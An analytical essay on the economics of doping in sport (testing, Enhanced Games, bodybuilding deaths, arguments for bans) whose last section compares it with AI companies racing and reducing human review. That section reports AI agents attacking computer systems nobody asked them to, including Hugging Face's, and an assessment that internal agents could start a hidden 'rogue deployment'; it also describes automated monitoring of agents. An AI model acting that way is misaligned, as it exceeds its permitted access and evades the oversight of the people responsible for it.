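This makes the comparison with the 2011 surveys less direct. Only 569 of the 1,808 athletes at the championships were endurance athletes, and 18% of them is about 100 people, or 6% of the whole field. The lower survey estimate, 21.2%, implies about 380 dopers, and the higher one, 43.6%, about 790. For either estimate to be right, most of the other dopers would have to be sprinters, throwers and jumpers using other drugs, or endurance athletes whose doping did not show in their blood. That is possible, but the blood data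 can't confirm it.

### Baseball

Major League Baseball gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it began with almost no testing. In 2003 the league tested players anonymously and without penalties, under an agreement that penalties would follow if more than 5% tested positive. The result was between 5% and 7%. In 2004 a first positive led only to treatment, and in 2005 it led to a 10-day suspension and was made public. The suspension rose to 50 games in 2006 and 80 games in 2014.

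Positive tests fell quickly, to about 1% in 2004. George Mitchell, a former senator whom the league hired to investigate, reported in 2007 that the use of detectable steroids appeared to have declined, but that players had turned to growth hormone, which the urine tests could not detect. Trial evidence suggests that growth hormone helps athletes much less than steroids do, so even players who switched may have gained less from doping than before.

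Home runs are the obvious measure of power, and they tell a confusing story.

| Season | Penalty for a first positive | Home runs per team per game |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | No testing | 1.17 |
| 2003 | None, anonymous tests | 1.07 |
| 2004 | Treatment | 1.12 |
| 2005 | 10 days | 1.03 |
| 2006 | 50 games | 1.11 |
| 2014 | 80 games | 0.86 |
| 2019 | 80 games | 1.39 |

Home runs had fallen by about a quarter by 2014, after testing became stricter. In 2019, under the same penalty, players hit more home runs than ever. Scientists working for the league attributed more than half of that increase to lower air resistance on the ball and the rest to how batters were swinging. Changes like these, as well as testing, could have contributed to the earlier drop.

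Baseball fans mostly stayed, and total attendance grew from about 68 million in 2003 to nearly 80 million in 2007. Cisyk and Courty (2017) found in *Do Fans Care About Compliance to Doping Regulations in Sports?* that attendance at a team's home games fell by 8% at first after a suspension, but the effect was gone after 15 days. An organizer in the customer model stops testing only if scandals cost him enough, and a loss this brief would rarely be enough. The German broadcasters, who left the Tour de France for years, behaved more like the customers in the model.

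### Testing old samples again

Anti-doping bodies can keep a sample for up to ten years and test it again when methods improve. The largest effort so far retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics. For London 2012 alone, the International Testing Agency counted 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. Laboratories had originally reported these samples as clean. Most of the new cases involved steroids, because chemists had since learned to detect traces that stay in the body much longer.

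The retests show how much the original tests missed, but they don't measure the share of Olympians who doped, because officials chose samples from the sports and countries they most suspected.

Retesting also adds to the expected sanction. Suppose that a test has a 10% chance of catching a doper at once, and a retest has a 20% chance of catching him later if the first test missed him. His total risk is then 28%. If being caught later hurt as much as being caught at once, the penalty needed to deter one of the two equal athletes would fall from 300 to about 107. Being caught later usually hurts less, because many athletes have retired by the time of the retest and have only their results left to lose. Marty and colleagues think that retesting may deter riders as much as current tests do, and may deter successful riders even more. It would be much less of a deterrent to a rider who dopes to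 keep his place on a team, because he has no medals to lose.

### When the enforcer fails

All of this assumes that the people running the tests want to find dopers. Marty and colleagues found that until about 2006 the UCI aimed to contain doping and protect cycling's image. The UCI announced tests in advance and blamed doping on a few individuals, though its leaders knew it was pervasive.

The International Cycling Union (UCI) favored Armstrong. In 1999 it accepted a backdated prescription from him. In 2005, after a newspaper reported that his samples from the 1999 Tour contained EPO, it commissioned an independent inquiry and then let his representatives help draft the report. In 2008 its president, Pat McQuaid, rejected staff advice and let Armstrong return to racing 13 days early, in time for the 2009 Tour Down Under in Australia. Later that day Armstrong told McQuaid that he would ride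 in the Tour of Ireland, a race organized by people McQuaid knew.

The commission did not find that Armstrong had bribed anyone. He had given the UCI money, but the commission found no link between the money and the cover-ups that critics alleged. Laboratory records showed that, contrary to rumor, he had not tested positive at the 2001 Tour de Suisse. The commission also did not find that UCI leaders knowingly let dopers continue. USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, was harsher, saying that the leaders had let some people be above the rules for more than a decade.

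The search for an EPO test had a similar problem. According to Marty and colleagues, the Italian doctor Francesco Conconi received Olympic money in the 1990s to develop one while supplying EPO to leading cyclists. He also chaired the UCI's medical commission. Prosecutors charged him, but the statute of limitations expired in 2003.

Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer appointed by WADA, reported in 2016 that a Russian state scheme to hide doping had benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports between 2011 and 2015. Officials at the sports ministry decided which positive results the Moscow laboratory would report, and at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi they had samples replaced. Russia's official testing figures for those years are therefore almost useless for measuring doping there. WADA learned of the scheme mainly from insiders, including the laboratory's former director. In 2019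 it banned Russia from major events for four years, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut to two.

The Chinese swimming cases are harder to judge. In January 2021, 23 elite swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug, at a domestic meet. China's anti-doping agency concluded that the drug had contaminated a hotel kitchen. It did not suspend them or announce the cases, and some of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. WADA decided that it could not disprove the explanation and did not appeal. *The New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD made the cases public in April 2024.

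Tygart accused WADA of a cover-up. Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor whom WADA asked to review the matter, found no favoritism and called the decision not to appeal reasonable. The United States government later withheld its 2024 contribution to WADA. Contaminated food would account for many swimmers testing positive for small amounts at the same meet, but investigators never explained how the drug got into the kitchen. Either way, rivals raced in Tokyo without knowing of the positives. Athletes who stay clean only if they trust the system lose more trust by learning of the positives from a newspaper three years later than they would have from an open case.

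### Fewer dopers or smaller doses?

There is fairly good evidence that testing limited the doses athletes took. In cycling, riders went from hematocrits above 60% to values under 50%, and later to the smaller changes that the passport allows. Riders' and doctors' accounts broadly match the blood data.

The evidence that fewer athletes doped is weaker. Baseball's positive tests fell by about four-fifths when penalties began, but only for drugs the tests could detect. In cycling, perhaps 60–90% of riders doped in the 1990s, and insiders' later estimates range from 20% to 90%. Relying on the lowest estimate alone would be too generous, but the end of team doping programs and the belief that a clean rider can now win both suggest a real decline. In athletics, the biological passport made no clear difference in its first two years.

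The share of positive tests cannot show whether doping has fallen, because it depends both on how many athletes dope and on how many dopers the tests catch. In 2023, about 0.8% of the roughly 289,000 samples in WADA's figures contained a prohibited substance. That rate would result if 40% of athletes doped and a test caught 2% of them, but also if doping halved to 20% and better tests caught 4%.

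The list of banned drugs also keeps growing. Chlebowska and colleagues describe a 2026 list that covers EPO, drugs that imitate it or make the body produce more of it, and gene doping. Laboratories need different methods to detect these, and they lack the reference material to confirm some findings. A low positive rate for a new drug may mean only that the test is new.

Stored samples offer a better comparison. If laboratories tested randomly chosen samples from 2008, 2012 and 2016 with one modern method, a change in the share of positives would not reflect a change in the test. The comparison would still not show whether testing, police raids or departing sponsors had caused the change. To learn that, a federation would have to introduce a new test at some events before others, preferably chosen by lot, and compare the two groups.

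## Competition with no ban

Some contests run without effective drug tests, so they offer another way to judge what testing does. The Enhanced Games invited athletes to dope openly in May 2026. Competitive bodybuilding has anti-doping rules but hardly tests anyone, and it has run this way long enough for researchers to count deaths among competitors.

### The Enhanced Games

Aron D'Souza, an Australian entrepreneur, founded the Enhanced Games in 2023 so that athletes could compete on drugs that other competitions ban. The first edition took place in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, with 42 swimmers, sprinters, weightlifters and strongman competitors. According to Golazo's preview, *Enhanced Games 2026 debutează în Las Vegas* (2026), the organizers allowed testosterone and other steroids, growth hormone, EPO and stimulants. They did not test for drugs, and swimmers could wear fast suits that their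 sport had banned in 2010.

Muller's *Enhanced Games* (2026) reports that each winner received $250,000 and that beating an official world record earned a $1 million bonus. It also reports the organizers' claim that 38 of the 42 athletes doped for eight weeks under medical supervision. During the event a giant screen showed what they were taking, and the Irish Examiner's *'Enhanced Games' sees just one world record broken* (2026) lists the percentage of athletes taking each substance. These percentages match whole numbers of athletes only if they are shares of all 42 entrants.

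| Drug | Share shown on the screen | Athletes, out of 42 | Share of the 38 who doped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testosterone | 90.5% | 38 | 100% |
| Growth hormone | 78.6% | 33 | 87% |
| Stimulants | 61.9% | 26 | 68% |
| EPO | 40.5% | 17 | 45% |

Everyone who doped apparently took testosterone, and there is good trial evidence that it increases strength. Growth hormone was the second most common drug, although trials have found that it doesn't increase strength. Another 17 athletes took EPO, an endurance drug, for events that lasted a minute or less. Even with doctors in charge and nothing to hide, athletes took drugs that nobody has shown to work in their events.

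Only one athlete beat a world record. Kristian Gkolomeev, a Greek swimmer, finished the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 faster than the official record that Cameron McEvoy had set in March. Gkolomeev wore one of the banned suits. He had already swum 20.89 in a special attempt in 2025, according to Ta Nea's *Enhanced Games* (2026). The Canadian weightlifter Boady Santavy failed three times to beat the world record in the snatch. The organizers then gave him a fourth attempt, which the usual rules do not allow, and he failed again.

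Three of the winners said they were clean. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 meters in 9.97 seconds, Tristan Evelyn won the women's in 11.25, and Hunter Armstrong won the men's 50-meter backstroke. Only four of the 42 entrants had not doped, and three of them won an event.

### Why the results say little about the drugs

Kerley's win doesn't show that the drugs don't work, because his rivals were probably a good deal slower than he is. He beat five doped men even though his time was about 2% slower than his personal best of 9.76 seconds. If drugs made a sprinter 1% faster, a man who runs 10.20 seconds clean would run about 10.10 and still lose to Kerley.

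The four clean athletes also chose not to dope. In Berentsen's model, a strong favorite gains less from doping than an underdog does, and so has less reason to do it. If the fastest entrants stayed clean because they felt they didn't need drugs, clean athletes would win often even if the drugs worked. There were also no tests to confirm that the four were clean.

Comparing athletes with their own past is more informative. Enhanced (2026), the company that runs the event, announced that 13 athletes had set 21 personal bests, on average at age 30 and six years after their previous best. Athletes that old don't often beat marks they set in their twenties, so this is some evidence that the drugs helped. However, the company sells testosterone and similar products to the public, the suits may account for part of the swimmers' gains, and several athletes had come out of retirement to train for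 the largest prizes of their careers. The other 29 athletes set no personal bests.

Eight weeks is also a short time for drugs that work mainly by helping athletes gain more from training. The world records the athletes were chasing may have been set by people who had doped for longer, since at least a fifth of the athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics had probably doped in the previous year.

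A proper test would randomly assign many more athletes of similar ability to take a drug or a placebo, and have them race several times in the same equipment. The suit alone could explain a margin as small as 0.07 seconds, or a third of one percent.

The Games are also a poor test of the doping race. In an ordinary race, the gains from doping cancel out when everybody dopes, because only the order of finish counts. A bonus for beating a world record pays for speed itself, so in principle all the athletes could earn more if they all doped. The company also had a commercial reason to recruit athletes who would use its drugs. Dowling and Thurston (2026), in *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas*, describe an invitation-only crowd, mostly influencers and potential investors, at an event that seemed designed to send people to the company's website. The fact that 38 of 42 athletes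 doped is therefore weak evidence of how many would dope at the Olympics if the ban ended.

The four athletes who abstained faced no penalty for doping and knew that nearly all of their rivals were doing it. Some of them may have wanted to keep competing in ordinary sport, where a positive test would make them ineligible, so the ban there could have influenced them. Stewart (2026), in *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, reports Armstrong's claim that eight national-team swimmers asked him how to enter the next Games. Armstrong had won $250,000 without drugs, so the swimmers may have been more interested in the money than in doping.

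### Health results and the plans for 2027

Three days after the event, Enhanced announced that every athlete had passed medical screening and gone home healthy, and that this validated its medical program and clinical study. The company does not appear to have published the study's health results since. In The Conversation's *Enhanced Games* (2026), members of an expert group on doping at Inserm, the French national health research institute, write that they cannot judge the effects on the athletes because nobody outside the company knows who took what dose. They also consider the study's methods and funding too poor for it to be reassuring.

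Even full publication would leave the health risks uncertain. If none of 38 athletes fell seriously ill, the true risk could still be as high as about 8%. The heart damage that researchers have linked to steroids also tends to appear over years, and the athletes in Las Vegas had taken the drugs for only eight weeks.

The company has promised a second Games in 2027, with $10 million for any man who beats Usain Bolt's 100-meter record of 9.58 seconds. LBC's *Will there be another Enhanced Games?* (2026) noted shortly after the first event that the organizers had not announced a date, a venue or a list of events. Enhanced has said its next step is endurance sports, where EPO and blood transfusions would matter most.

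Money may decide whether it happens. According to an article from Bangor University, shares in the company behind the Enhanced Games lost nearly half their value within days. Blasting News' *Enhanced Games, un debutto da 62 milioni di dollari di perdita netta* (2026) puts the company's second-quarter loss at $61.9 million, on revenue of $17.7 million, and reports that it is moving toward smaller, cheaper events. In the models, a prize ten times larger makes athletes accept ten times as much harm for the same gain in their chance of winning. But a prize only for beating the 100 m world record of 9.58 seconds is worth little to a sprinter who runs 10.0, whatever drugs he takes.

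### Deaths among bodybuilders

Bodybuilders compete on how their muscles look, and steroids build muscle. *Mortality in male bodybuilding athletes* (Vecchiato, Ermolao and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys showing that more than 75% of male competitors use them. The International Fitness and Bodybuilding Federation has rules in line with the World Anti-Doping Code. But it holds more than 6,000 competitions a year, and WADA's latest figures at the time of the study showed only 80 samples, 13% of them positive, so a competitor could expect to go his whole career without a test.

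The researchers listed 20,286 men who had entered IFBB events between 2005 and 2020, then searched the web for each man's name together with words for death in five languages, up to July 2023. They found 121 deaths and classified 46 as sudden cardiac deaths, in which the heart stops without warning. *Mortality in female bodybuilding athletes* (Vecchiato, Ermolao and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for 9,447 women and found 32 deaths, ten of them sudden cardiac deaths.

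| Group | Sudden cardiac deaths per 100,000 athletes per year |
|---|---|
| Men, professional | 194 |
| Men, amateur | 12 |
| Men's bodybuilding, no weight limit | 28 |
| Men's classic physique, weight limited by height | 6 |
| Women, professional | 54 |
| Women, amateur | 2 |

The risk of death rises steeply with the level of competition. Of 100 men who had competed in the open class of Mr. Olympia, the sport's top contest, seven died during the study, five of them probably from sudden cardiac death, at an average age of 36. In the results of the men's study, professionals had about five times the amateurs' risk of death from any cause and about 16 times their risk of sudden cardiac death. The abstract gives the fivefold figure for sudden cardiac death instead.

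That gap is probably too large. Newspapers and fans report a famous bodybuilder's death, but a web search may miss an amateur's. The amateurs' death rate from all causes was 45 per 100,000 a year, lower than the rate for men in their thirties in most countries, so the search must have missed many deaths. Among men who had competed within the past year, whose deaths would be harder to miss, the gap in sudden cardiac deaths was about sixfold, though that figure is based on only 11 deaths.

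The study also does not show that drugs killed these men. It had toxicology reports for five of them, three of which found steroids, and no information on what the living competitors took. Bodybuilders also train to extremes, starve themselves before a contest and dehydrate themselves, sometimes with diuretics, all of which strains the heart. Five of the men died during or soon after an event. A 2026 review, *Anabolic–Androgenic Steroid Use, All-Cause Mortality, and Major Cardiovascular Outcomes*, limited its pooled estimates to people with confirmed steroid use and therefore left out the bodybuilding studies.

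The autopsies point toward steroids. *Dead Bodybuilders Speaking from the Heart* (Escalante, Darrow and colleagues, 2022) reviewed public autopsy reports for six bodybuilders who died before age 50. Their hearts weighed 575 grams on average, compared with 332 grams for a typical man. Hard strength training thickens the heart wall a little, but Vecchiato and colleagues note that healthy athletes rarely have thickening as severe as these men had. Escalante and colleagues found the six men by searching for dead bodybuilders, so the sample is not representative.

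The evidence suggests that elite bodybuilding is dangerous and that drugs are probably a large part of the reason, but nobody can say how large. The Barbell, a bodybuilding fan site, did its own count and found that professionals born in the 1960s were dying at nearly the same rate as American men in general. That is less alarming than the figures for sudden cardiac death, but men fit enough to become professional athletes ought to live longer than average.

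Bodybuilding therefore supports the claim that informed athletes may not stop. Many professionals discuss their drug use openly, and they have seen famous colleagues die. At the measured rate of 194 in 100,000 a year, a professional would have about a 2% chance of sudden cardiac death over ten years. When Connor and colleagues put Goldman's question to athletes at a Canadian meet, nearly all of them refused a gold medal in return for certain death within five years. A 2% chance is a much smaller risk, and an athlete could know the figure and still decide that his career was worth it.

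In bodybuilding, the pressure to beat rivals is harder to separate from what athletes want for themselves. A cyclist has no use for thick blood except to go faster, but many bodybuilders want to be huge, and some would take steroids even if they never competed. Classic physique limits a man's weight according to his height, so he has less reason to take very large doses. The rate of sudden cardiac death in that division was about a fifth of the rate in the division with no weight limit. This is consistent with competition pushing doses up and the weight limit reducing that pressure. However, only two men in classic physique died this way, and the men who choose that division may be more cautious to begin with.

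### Tested and untested federations

Some strength sports let athletes choose which rules to compete under. The International Powerlifting Federation follows WADA's rules, while other powerlifting organizations hold meets with no drug tests. Bodybuilding has "natural" federations that test their competitors. If every athlete who wanted a clean contest joined a tested federation and every athlete who wanted to dope joined an untested one, nobody would need to dope just to keep up.

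Most athletes say they prefer a contest without doping, though a minority prefer one in which both sides dope, so tested and untested federations would each attract competitors. But a lifter who dopes has a bigger advantage over clean rivals than over doped ones, so a tested federation also attracts some of the people it is meant to exclude. Separate federations keep the two groups apart only if the tests are good enough to make dopers compete in the untested one.

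The one useful comparison suggests that some dopers avoid tested federations but others don't. The International Powerlifting Federation tested about ten times as many samples as the IFBB, and the share of positives was about a fifth as high. About 20 of its roughly 800 samples were positive. Some of those lifters may have taken a banned substance by accident, and testers may have targeted lifters they suspected. The rest had doped in a federation that tests, although many of them could have lifted legally in one that doesn't. The figures don't measure how many dopers chose an untested federation, and nobody seems to have tracked lifters moving between tested and untested federations.

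A separate tested federation gives athletes a real alternative only if it also offers money and prestige. A bodybuilder who wants to win Mr. Olympia has to compete against men who take steroids, because no natural contest is as prestigious. He can leave, but he would have to give up the career he wanted. Clean cyclists in the 1990s had the same choice. In most Olympic sports the most prestigious contest is tested, and the Enhanced Games had to offer $25 million in prize money to compete with it.

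### Should sport permit safe doses?

In 2004 the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Bennett Foddy and Matthew Clayton proposed that sport should allow performance-enhancing drugs in safe doses and check athletes' health instead of testing for drugs. They argued that this would be fairer and would leave athletes healthier. The Enhanced Games draw on their argument. The Inserm experts object that the argument relies on economists' models and has no empirical basis.

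Cycling's hematocrit limit gives some evidence of what permitting a fixed dose would do, because in practice it worked like a permitted dose of EPO. It probably made the heaviest users safer, but it may also have drawn in riders who had held out. A permitted dose would probably likewise reduce deaths among athletes who would dope anyway and increase the number who dope. Which effect matters more depends on how harmful the dose is and how many athletes are clean to start with. A safe limit that looks attractive in a field where 80% already dope could harm more people than it protects in one where 20% do.

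A safe dose is also easier to define for EPO than for steroids. A quick test can detect the thick blood that EPO causes, but the enlarged heart that steroids can cause develops over years, and a doctor can't confirm from any single reading that a dose is safe. Supervision on the Las Vegas model also takes a lot of labor. Ta Nea reproduces the company's statement that its staff adjusted athletes' drug protocols by hand 274 times in eight weeks, or about seven times for each athlete who doped. Few sports could afford to do that for every athlete.

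Chwang argues that a sport that allowed doping up to a safe dose would still need testers, because an athlete who took more would gain an advantage over those who kept to the limit. Any limit would also be arbitrary, because the risk rises gradually with the dose and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Once a sport is paying for tests to enforce a limit, setting the limit at zero costs little more. He makes an exception for medicines such as cold remedies, because letting athletes treat an illness is worth the trouble of arguing over a limit.

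Chwang's own argument for a ban is that each athlete would rather have doping banned for everyone than allowed for everyone. He compares doping to ice hockey, where players went without helmets for a small competitive edge until the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979. On this view, a ban gives athletes something they want and cannot get on their own.

Athletes who respond unusually well to a drug might not want a ban. Chwang replies that no athlete has good reason to believe he is one of them. That is doubtful in cycling, where a rider with a naturally low hematocrit knew that the limit allowed him a larger boost than it allowed most of his rivals. Nearly half of the athletes who admitted doping also preferred a contest in which both sides dope. Chwang's second reply holds up better. For every athlete who would win a prize only if doping were allowed, another would win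 it only under a ban. Their claims cancel out, and since only allowing doping damages anyone's health, the sport should choose the ban.

His argument applies only if officials can enforce the ban, and he says they might not be able to if testers can detect one drug but not a cheap substitute. Athletes will then switch, and the ban may be pointless. His example is EPO and blood transfusions, and riders probably did switch to transfusions after EPO testing began in 2001. By his standard, cycling's ban was hard to justify at the time. It became easier to justify once officials could use the biological passport to detect the effects of both methods.

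Critics doubt that harm justifies a ban, because some uses of banned drugs do little damage. They also ask why harm from drugs should be treated differently from the concussions, broken bones and ruined knees that sport accepts. Part of the answer is that sports do limit other harms when they can do so without spoiling the contest. Besides hockey's helmets, Chwang mentions limits on training hours in American college sports. Still, the critics are right that the case for a ban varies with the drug. It is strong for the doses that professional bodybuilders seem to take, but Chwang says his argument gives no reason to ban a harmless drug.

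The critics also deny that the benefits of doping cancel out when everyone does it. The Enhanced Games support this a little, since the drugs may have allowed some athletes to return from retirement and beat their old times, which they could value wherever they finished. Spectators could value faster races too, but they had little to enjoy with one record in 22 events. The benefits largely cancel out where fans and athletes care mostly about who wins, as Chwang thinks they do in top-level sport.

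Consent does not settle the matter either. The Inserm experts point out that nobody forced the athletes in Las Vegas to take part, so it is hard to say that the event violated their rights. They could have raced clean, as four of them did, or stayed away. A young athlete who could only turn professional in a sport that permitted doping would have less choice. No rule would forbid his team from ordering him to dope, as Armstrong ordered Vande Velde to do.

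## Whether organizations that delegate to AI face the same problem

Leaders of AI companies describe a pressure much like the one the US Postal riders described. Rivals are moving fast, and a company that holds back alone expects to lose. Economists have modeled this pressure among firms and governments, not athletes, so the parallels with doping are inferences from comparing their models with models of doping.

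An organization delegates to AI when it gives an AI system work or decisions that people used to do or check. This becomes risky when nobody can check the work well enough to catch a mistake, or a harmful act by the system, before it does damage. A programmer who reads every line of code an AI system writes is still checking its work. If he stops because a rival ships software faster, he is taking a risk to keep up, as many cyclists did when they used EPO.

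### One company's figures

Anthropic uses its AI system Claude to build its next models. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figures use a 0-to-5 scale developed by the research organization Epoch AI. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, which counts as leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which the AI works without people.

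Anthropic measured itself, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it used internal records such as office chat messages on Slack. The exact share depends on how the company interpreted those records, but a rise from almost nothing to a quarter is too large to be explained by interpretation alone.

About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screens each action before it happens. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analyzed for August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human. People supervise the tasks, but software does nearly all the screening of individual actions.

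METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

Checking also slows a company down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A company in that position can go faster by reviewing less, even if it delegates no more work.

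METR published outside evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR says that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

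Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company had told investors that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

### What AI companies knew and wanted

The claim about doping was that athletes knew of the harm and wanted clean competition but doped because their rivals did, and that more information would not have stopped them. The evidence that AI companies fit this description is uneven.

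Like the riders who took EPO, leaders of organizations that delegate to AI know of the danger in general terms but can't measure it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build the next AI. He was also reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his judgment, and nobody has data on how often such an event would occur.

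Several also say they would prefer a slower race. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him and that Elon Musk endorsed the call, though he doubted that research itself would slow. They do not want a ban, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His proposal is closer to a limit on doses than to the World Anti-Doping Code.

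The best evidence that rivals matter is a change Anthropic made to its own rules in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, under which the company will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Similarly, the strong favorite in Berentsen's model stays clean because he would probably win anyway, but dopes when a challenger gets too close.

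Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its figures to shift if the industry coordinated on pace. Anthropic is admitting that its present choices depend on what others do, although it doesn't say how much.

Competitors sometimes take business that a cautious company gives up. Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's safety concerns, so the deal does not prove that OpenAI's standards were lower. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so Anthropic did not lose in every market.

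The claim that knowing about the harm does not stop the race holds up less well. Anthropic's delegation grew from 1% to 26% while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was becoming more alarmed, which fits the claim. But Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. It did not wait for its rivals, so bad news about harm can stop a company at least for a while. Amodei's position changed too. He writes that a slowdown made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

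### How far to believe an executive

Executives choose when to write essays and have something to sell, whereas the US Postal riders testified under penalty of perjury. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not require giving up commercial advantage.

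A leader motivated by self-interest would therefore publish much the same essay as one motivated by fear. UChicago Harris (2026), describing research by two of its economists and a colleague, suggests a third reading, that firms want rules for everyone because rules would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. The call for rules would then be both sincere and self-interested, as when a cyclist hopes for an EPO test that would relieve the pressure to dope.

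Sacrifices are better evidence, and Anthropic made one when it refused the Defense Department. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but this is his own account. Employees who leave have less to gain from reassuring investors. Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September. His warning is evidence that some insiders thought the danger was serious, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if its rivals slowed down.

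### When a catastrophe would hit every firm

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the paper the Chicago article describes, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but makes the firm less likely to build AGI first.

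As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda, they do so because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

A simpler game with invented payoffs shows how this changes the effect of warnings. Two firms decide whether to race for a prize of 100. If both race, each wins half the time. If either races, there is a chance of a catastrophe that harms both equally.

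| Expected loss to each firm from a catastrophe | Each, if both hold back | Each, if both race | Lone racer | Firm that holds back alone | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | −30 | 20 | −80 | Both race |
| 120 | 0 | −70 | −20 | −120 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

A firm whose rival is already racing gains 50 by joining in, whether the expected loss is 80, 120 or 12,000, because it faces that loss anyway, so no loss is large enough to stop it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result for powers racing to AGI, where the catastrophe cancels out of the calculation and the players race however large it is. An athlete, by contrast, can avoid the harm of EPO by refusing it, so a large enough harm stops him whatever his rivals do.

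Better information still matters because it can change the firms' incentives. With an expected loss of 80, racing is a dominant strategy. If both firms learn that the loss is really 120, they are in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Learning this doesn't stop a race that has already begun, but each firm would then stop if it had proof that its rival had stopped.

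The example assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If joining the race added more than 50 to a firm's own expected loss, the firm would stay out even against a racing rival. Some firms instead believe that joining can reduce the danger. Amodei says that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic partly because they thought a careful company could reduce the total risk. Cyclists did not claim that they took EPO to make the sport safer. If these firms are right, entering the race does some good, but their belief is convenient for them and could be mistaken.

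In the Chicago model, when a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Haugen's doping game, an athlete's promise to stay clean changes nothing, because his rival dopes either way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. In the invented game, that estimate determines the choice between the two rows.

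### Releasing a product before testing it

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study a more ordinary decision, when to release a product that may be unsafe. Each of two firms can release now or spend a period testing. If a product is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe, and the firm pays only part of the cost and withdraws the product. A firm that releases while its rival waits keeps the larger share of the market afterwards. The paper assumes that releasing without testing loses money on average in the first period. If it made money, the two firms would do best jointly by releasing at once, and there would be no race to the bottom.

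Suppose the market is worth 100 in each of two periods. The technology has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe. If it is, both firms' versions are unsafe, and a period of testing always reveals this. The firms that released an unsafe product pay a total of 500 in liability. A firm that releases alone can then expect 80 in sales minus 100 in liability, a loss of 20. The table adds the second period.

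| Market share that a lone early firm keeps | Each, if both wait | Each, if both release early | Lone early firm | Firm that waits alone | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 30 | 36 | 24 | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| 80% | 40 | 30 | 44 | 16 | Both release early |

The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma with an 80% share and in an assurance game with a 70% share. Choi and colleagues call the race in the assurance game FOMO-driven, after "fear of missing out". In that game, a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to.

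Information about harm can deter early release here if it concerns the firm's own costs. If liability rose from 500 to 650, neither firm would release early, even with an 80% share at stake. But the firms' payoffs leave out damage that falls on other people. If the firms learned that a catastrophe would cost society twice as much as they had thought, and the law did not make them pay more, they would act the same as before.

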